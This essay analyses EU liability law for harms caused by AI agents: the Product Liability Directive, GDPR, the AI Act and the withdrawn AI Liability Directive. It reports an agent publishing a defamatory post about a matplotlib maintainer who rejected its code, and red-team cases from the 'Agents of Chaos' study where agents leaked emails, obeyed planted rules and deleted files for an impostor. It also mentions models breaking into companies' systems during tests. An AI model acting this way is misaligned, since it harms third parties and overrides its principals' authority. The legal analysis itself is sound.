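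In the latest ruling, *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the judges accepted that loss of control over data, or uncertainty about what has happened to them, can be damage, but claimants get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause. A man in Austria had signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later to see his data, and demanded €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician alleged that he did this to companies systematically. Developers will probably cite the ruling against users who gave an agent their whole mailbox. The comparison is weak because those users wanted an assistant and were not trying to create a claim, and it does not apply to a friend whose messages were in the mailbox.

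National courts do not apply these rulings uniformly. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice repeated its view that mere loss of control over personal data is damage, in a case about music-streaming data that appeared on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes that the case did not depend on this view, because someone had misused the data. The Court of Justice still requires claimants to prove actual damage distinct from the breach itself. The sum at stake for any one person is small. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook profiles, the German court suggested about €100 for loss of control. The total could be much larger if an agent leaked a million mailboxes, because consumer bodies can bring representative actions under the GDPR.

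The gap is larger when the user is a private individual, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. If my neighbour's agent forwards my account of a divorce to a family chat group, my neighbour has not breached the regulation. I could still claim against the agent's provider if it processes the messages on its servers as a controller or processor. If the agent runs entirely on my neighbour's laptop, I may have nobody to sue under the GDPR.

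### An agent that attacks someone's reputation

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, turned it down. The agent responded with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

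Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and often answered its queries with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The evidence for autonomy includes an unbroken 59-hour run of activity that included the code, the article and a later apology. However, the operator's denials come from someone nobody can identify, and the only activity log is the agent's public record on GitHub.

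If the same thing happened to a maintainer in the Union, the Directive would not cover the damage to the maintainer's reputation. It would cover a medically certified illness caused by the article, but the maintainer would need a manufacturer to sue. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which is open-source, so its developers might be exempt. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and the maintainer could not easily tell which one had produced the article.

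National law on defamation and personality rights is the usual remedy. German courts recognise a general right of personality under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, which does not cover purely financial loss. A victim can have an unlawful statement removed without proving fault, but gets money for non-material harm only if the infringement is serious and nothing else would make up for it. A claim over the agent's posts would depend heavily on their wording. Calling a maintainer prejudiced is probably an opinion, which the law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact, but Shambaugh says the posts also contained obvious factual errors.

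Which of Shambaugh's three explanations is true may make little difference to liability. Someone who orders or writes a defamatory article is at fault in the ordinary way. Someone who connects an agent to a public blog, tells it not to ask questions and never reads the result has arguably been negligent. Finding that person in time is harder than establishing fault, because a victim of defamation in France generally has three months from publication to sue, and an operator can stay anonymous for longer than that.

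The GDPR offers a second route, because it lists damage to reputation among the possible consequences of a data breach. Since *Lindqvist* (2003), publishing personal data on the open internet has not counted as an exempt household activity, even when a private individual does it. A German victim whose case is not serious enough for damages under personality law might therefore claim under Article 82, which has no threshold of seriousness. The operator would answer that the published article contributed to public debate, which Member States must protect through exemptions for journalism and other expression.

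Developers can sometimes be held liable for defamatory output. Montagnani and colleagues mention search engines' autocomplete suggestions as an earlier source of defamation by software, and in 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for them once it knew that they infringed someone's rights. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group. But Grok posts from the company's own account, and a developer has a stronger defence when somebody else has connected its model to a blog.

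### When distress becomes an injury

Under recital 21 of the Directive, psychological harm is compensable only if it is medically recognised and medically certified, affects the victim's general state of health, and is of a kind that could require therapy or treatment. Courts should take into account the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

Imagine that Marta and Jonas use the same agent to manage their calendars, and talk to it in the evenings. After a faulty update, it starts telling them both that their friends find them tiresome. Marta is miserable for a month, sleeps badly and pays €160 for two sessions with a counsellor. Jonas stops going out, and a psychiatrist diagnoses him with depression. Therapy costs him €2,000 and he loses €3,000 in wages.

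If both can prove that the defect caused their harm, Jonas can claim the €5,000. He can also claim for his suffering where national law allows it, as section 253 of the German Civil Code does for damage to health. Marta can claim nothing, not even the €160, which is a pure economic loss because it did not result from an injury.

The threshold is lower than "depression" might suggest, because the classification also includes adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress that often passes within months. A doctor might have diagnosed Marta with it, but she never saw one, so she has no certificate. A certificate seems a rather arbitrary way to separate two people whom the same update harmed, but without a test like this a court would have to decide how much unhappiness a talking product may cause.

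Real cases are likely to develop more slowly. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a chatbot can reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Labelling the chatbot as an AI may not help, and some evidence suggests that it deepens users' trust. Liability under the Directive normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, but the period is 25 years where symptoms are slow to emerge. The court also presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. Until there are similar cases to compare, this presumption will be of little use to someone like Jonas, who may have had other reasons to be depressed.

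The developer might also argue that its agent's messages are information, which is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An agent differs in at least one respect, because it generates its messages as it runs, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". I expect this to be one of the first points developers contest.

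If a user dies, the family may also have a claim. Krook mentions a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to take his own life. The Directive lists death as compensable damage, and recital 27 extends compensation to people who suffer because of harm to the direct victim, if national law does so.

Consumers who are manipulated by an AI agent but do not become ill have to claim under other law. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices let consumers claim damages from a business whose practices have harmed them. A business could well breach those rules if it designs an agent to exploit a lonely user's feelings whenever the user tries to cancel a subscription. The damages would most naturally cover the subscription fees and would be unlikely to cover the loneliness.

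### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act gives individuals two rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

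Neither right comes with compensation. An authority can fine a company, but the complainant does not receive the fine. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If that is right, many complaints about such agents would be justified, but the complainants would still receive no compensation.

An explanation may be more useful to a rejected job applicant, because it could supply the facts that shift the burden of proof under equality law. Applicants for flats are worse off because private letting is not among the Act's high-risk uses. An agent that ranks tenants comes under Article 86 only if it also does something that is on the list, such as assessing creditworthiness. The start date of the right to an explanation is also debatable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the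 rules that define high-risk systems, and Article 86 is not one of those rules but depends on them.

The Act might lead to damages indirectly if German courts decided that its duties are meant to protect the victim, as section 823(2) of the Civil Code requires. It is unclear whether they will.

### Whom the victim can sue

Under the GDPR, the victim of a leak can recover for annoyance alone, which the Directive would never allow, and a job applicant claiming discrimination need not prove that the employer was careless. But these laws mostly bind the organisation that uses the agent, and the defect may be the work of a developer several contracts away, so they may not remove the need for the Directive to cover these harms. Nannini and colleagues stress that the companies behind the model and the agent may be different from each other and from the organisation using the agent.

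In 2014 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a rejected applicant could claim compensation under equality law only from the employer, not from the recruitment firm the employer had used. A software developer is further from the hiring decision than a recruitment firm. The GDPR merely encourages product makers to take data protection into account. If an employer buys an agent and runs it on its own servers, and the developer never handles the data, the developer is neither a controller nor a processor.

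A developer that runs the agent itself may be liable. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates a person's score and a lender draws strongly on that score. The same reasoning might apply to a company that hosts a screening agent and sends employers its rankings. A hosting company that acts only as a processor is liable if it neglects its own duties, such as keeping data secure, or departs from the controller's lawful instructions. If it is responsible for any of the damage, the victim can claim full compensation from it.

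This may not matter to many victims, because an employer can usually pay €9,000, and can try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. It matters when the user of the agent is anonymous, like MJ Rathbun's operator, or a private person outside the GDPR, like the neighbour with the laptop. It also matters for prevention. If 500 employers use the same biased agent, each may face a claim or two and settle, while the one company that could correct the bias hears about it only if its customers complain. A victim who wants to sue that company directly will usually have to prove fault under national law, and the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove, was withdrawn.

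## The dispute over whether the list is too narrow

Few critics of the EU's liability rules for AI want to add harms to the list in Article 6. Most want to make it easier to prove claims under national law, which people have to rely on for harms the list excludes. That might help someone whose agent booked the wrong flights, depending on the proposal and often on the country.

### What a victim outside the list loses

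A consumer whose AI agent deleted private photographs and booked the wrong flights has two very different cases against the manufacturer. If the claim over the photographs is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer under Article 9 to disclose evidence, such as activity logs and test results, in a form that people can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask to see the instructions the consumer typed.

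The Directive's presumptions help the consumer if the manufacturer withholds the logs or if the logs are too complex to prove anything with. If the consumer proves that the agent tends to confuse folders, the court also presumes that this tendency caused the deletion.

None of these rules applies to the flights. A claim against the developer normally requires proof of fault, so a developer that tested its agent properly can win even if the agent plainly malfunctioned. German courts have softened this requirement since the fowl pest case of 1968, in which a contaminated vaccine killed a farmer's chickens. The Federal Court of Justice made the manufacturer prove that it was not at fault. But this shift in the burden of proof helps only when the harm is to an interest protected by section 823(1) of the Civil Code, which does not protect money as such.

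No-fault liability may help claimants less than its name suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) notes that few people sued under the 1985 directive and even fewer won. In Bertolini's view, asking whether a product was as safe as people may expect reintroduces the question of fault. If so, the consumer in the flights example mainly loses the directive's help with evidence. Bertolini is sceptical about that help too, because the new presumptions largely codify solutions that courts had already developed. But courts had developed them unevenly, so the presumptions should still help claimants in some countries.

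### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, alongside its revision of the product liability rules. Under the Commission's updated draft, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), the product rules would cover manufacturers' no-fault liability for certain types of damage, mainly to individuals, while the AI Liability Directive would cover mainly fault-based claims, for "any type of damage and any type of victim", including companies.

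The proposed AI Liability Directive would have changed only how claimants could prove their case, and national law would still have decided which losses to compensate. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the proposal's two main tools. Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, the category that the AI Act regulates most strictly. Article 4 would have let courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

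An agent that books holidays is not normally high-risk, so the consumer could not have used Article 3 to obtain the logs. In France, the consumer would have had to prove that the developer breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of loss before a court could presume that the breach led to the wrong booking. In Germany, the consumer would usually have had no tort claim for the lost money, so the draft would not have helped. Nannini quotes Niehoff as writing that the draft covered "pure financial losses", but it did so only where national law already covered them.

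The proposal would have done more for the job applicant whom a biased agent ranked last. Agents that screen applicants are classed as high-risk, so the applicant could have sought disclosure of evidence from the developer. Equality law gives the applicant an easier claim against the employer, but usually none against the developer.

Governments were never enthusiastic about the proposal. According to Nannini, disclosure caused the most discussion in the Council because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for it, was publicly defending it that day. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal.

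### What the critics propose

Nannini argues that the proposal covered "precisely the novel risks most characteristic of AI systems", and lists discrimination, violations of privacy and infringements of personality rights, but not financial errors. For the listed harms, the proposal would have been most useful against developers, because data protection and equality law already make it easier to sue the organisations that use AI.

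Nannini also objects that the withdrawal leaves companies facing 27 national liability regimes, which big American firms can afford to study and European start-ups cannot. This argument is weaker than it seems because the proposal set only minimum rules. Member States could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants, so companies would still have had to check the law in each country. The economic stakes were also modest. The Commission estimated that the proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Nannini cites losses of hundreds of billions a year, but that figure covers regulatory fragmentation in general.

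Bertolini shares the worry about fragmentation but thinks adopting the proposal unchanged would have been even worse than withdrawing it, because courts would have struggled to fit its presumptions into 27 different laws of fault and it would have blocked anything better. Bertolini would instead make the providers and professional users of high-risk systems strictly liable for the harm those systems cause. The victim would not have to prove a defect, and the defendant could avoid liability only by showing an event beyond anyone's control, or perhaps total recklessness by the victim. A company that paid could then recover the money from others in the supply chain.

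Under this plan, EU law would not limit the types of damage covered or the amount of compensation. Bertolini clearly has financial loss in mind, because one argument against a €2 million cap is that it could be far too low for a failure in automated trading. But the AI Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary trading or shopping, so neither the €3,000 share sale nor the wrong flights would qualify. A borrower wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring agent might recover a financial loss if national law compensates it.

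According to the European Parliament's summary, its own impact study, published on 19 September 2024, recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability. Since many consumer agents run on general-purpose models, this would have covered far more of them than Bertolini's plan. The study also discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. The recommendations in the summary concern which systems to cover and how to assign liability, not which losses to compensate. Financial loss would therefore still depend on national law, at least in the fault-based part.

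Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who steered the proposal through Parliament, answers the complaint about red tape in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*. He points out that liability rules apply only after harm has occurred and do not require companies to redesign anything. Companies would probably need insurance, but by the Commission's figures 85% of products and services sold in the single market already have it. That figure offers little guidance on whether insurers would cover an agent's bad trades. Zenner argues for the withdrawn proposal or a regulation in its place. Reviving the proposal would help people recover lost money only where national law already allows a claim.

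The debate returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026, after AI models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the proposal's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, when a developer may be able to argue that the Directive does not yet apply. Covering that stage could help people harmed by an unreleased model, but it would not by itself change what counts as damage.

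Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the law holds the manufacturer liable. The comparison supports treating AI companies like other manufacturers, which the Directive already does for the kinds of harm an explosion causes. If a charger fails and its owner misses a flight because the boarding pass was on the phone, product liability law does not compensate the fare. People who want agents' financial errors covered are therefore asking for more than equal treatment and need a different argument, such as that an agent, unlike a charger, can spend its owner's money.

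*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act. Benifei said that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions. That would justify making proof easier, but not necessarily lengthening the list of damage. In April 2025, Benifei and Voss wrote to the Commission asking for an updated proposal. According to Nannini, they recalled that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would provide them.

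### The case for a short list

Recital 22 mentions the risk of excessive litigation only as a reason to exclude data used for work, but the same worry applies to lost money. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent order a €15 item twice for two million users. Most could return the second item, but EU law lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over defective products, so if the directive covered lost money, the developer could face a claim for €30 million. But the same legislature abolished the €500 deductible for property damage, so it cannot have been determined to keep small claims out of court.

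Manufacturers and their insurers also have reason to prefer harms that they can measure. This is a good reason not to compensate every unpleasant conversation with an agent, but a weak reason to exclude a wrongly booked flight, because the price is on the booking. Courts find it much harder to put a figure on the pain of a scald, which the Directive covers if national law does. However, insurers cannot easily predict the total of such financial losses, because it depends on how much money people entrust to their agents.

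Several governments doubted that there was a problem to solve. Nannini reports that France led the opposition in the Council, and by October 2024 was saying that the proposal "does not seem justified" and might "do more harm than good". It thought existing national law might be enough. French law already compensates purely financial loss, so French consumers have less need of a new right. But legal systems like France's are also where easier proof would have most helped people who had lost money. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden broadly supported the proposal's aims but found it too complex.

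Czechia observed that nobody had produced court cases showing the need for new legislation. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a Liberal member of Parliament had heard from many stakeholders that existing law already dealt with every known case. Taken literally, that claim is wrong about purely financial loss in Germany, but the lack of court cases is a stronger argument against new legislation. The Commission replied that the cost of proving a case deters people from suing, which would explain why there are no cases. A lack of victims would also explain it, and a legislature that acts before there are any cases has to guess which harms matter.

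In January 2025, a draft opinion from Parliament's single market committee, written by the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, called the proposal "premature and unnecessary" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). The committee's final opinion in May asked for the proposal's rejection. "Premature" is easier to defend than "unnecessary", because the new product liability rules did not yet apply to any product and nobody could know how many victims they would leave without compensation.

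### Whether the AI Act is enough

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on recent amendments to the AI Act, said in the October debate that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, also considers the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Jahangir notes that she repeated the point at a summit in Dublin that month.

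According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU reasons that the Act makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or bans. This is an argument about prevention, but as Benifei put it, fines can punish a violation without compensating its victims. Virkkunen was responding to fears that AI might escape human control, so it would be unfair to read her words as a considered view on compensation. The objection applies more directly to Kokalari, because she spoke in a debate where liability was a main point of dispute.

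Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and concern for reputation instead. If that is right, lawmakers who mainly want fewer accidents should concentrate on enforcing the AI Act, and the only argument for liability is that it compensates victims. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and the most capable models, and are not designed to prevent errors such as an agent making a booking for the wrong month.

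The Commission gave the best answer to the claim that safety law is enough. In its explanation of the AI Liability Directive, it called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin" and accepted that safety rules reduce risks without eliminating them. When the remaining risks cause harm outside Article 6, the victim bears the loss unless other law provides compensation.

### How common are financial errors?

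Critics of Article 6 often assume that agents typically cause the harms it excludes. The most detailed evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead, overload or otherwise break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same open-source software as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The table sorts the study's eleven main cases by principal harm, as if each had happened to a private user.

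| What happened | Cases | Damage listed in Article 6? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted or reset files, memories or settings | 3 | Yes, data |
| An agent disclosed private emails or personal details | 2 | No |
| An agent wasted computing power or stopped providing its service | 3 | No |
| An agent followed planted rules and removed people from a chat server | 1 | No |
| An agent spread a false accusation | 1 | No |
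| Two agents taught each other a skill, with no harm | 1 | No |

Only three of the ten harmful cases involve listed damage, and a claim over one of those would bring little compensation. In that case, an agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret it had promised to keep, but the messages survived on the provider's server and the owner reinstalled the program. In a more serious case, a researcher adopted the owner's display name and opened a new private chat. The agent mistook the researcher for the owner and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. A private owner could have a claim for that lost data, even though an impostor contributed to the loss.

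So the study supports the view that the list leaves out much of what agents do wrong, but it offers much less support for the view that financial errors are typical. The clearest financial loss came from two agents that kept replying to each other for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, which would cost a few dollars at most. Leaks, which data protection law already covers, were a more serious problem.

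However, the researchers did not give the agents payment cards or brokerage accounts, so the agents had little opportunity to make a bad purchase or trade. Shapira and colleagues also set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Some agents do lose money when developers give it to them. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and ended with less money than it started with. Newer models may well do better, and a single shop is not enough to show how often consumers lose money.

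Incident databases are poorly suited to counting purely financial losses caused by AI agents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports, and journalists are far more likely to write about an agent that defames someone than about one that wastes €900 on flights. A useful count would also have to separate agents from other AI systems, and purely financial losses from those that follow an injury or damage to property or data. Complaints to banks, brokers and consumer organisations would probably be a better source.

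### The Commission's position and the first evaluation

ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* reports that after the Commission announced the withdrawal, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, hinted that a revised approach to AI liability might follow. In the October 2026 debate, the Commission defended its decision. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said the Commission had supported the proposal but met "a big reluctance by the Council". He said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Soares does not report any promise of a new proposal.

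Under Article 20, the Commission must evaluate how the Directive is working by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Its report must cover costs and benefits and the availability of insurance. Under Article 19, Member States must publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in cases brought under the Directive, which should show how people whose photographs an agent deleted have fared. People for whom an agent booked the wrong flight will have sued under other law or given up, so the Commission will learn little about them unless it looks elsewhere.
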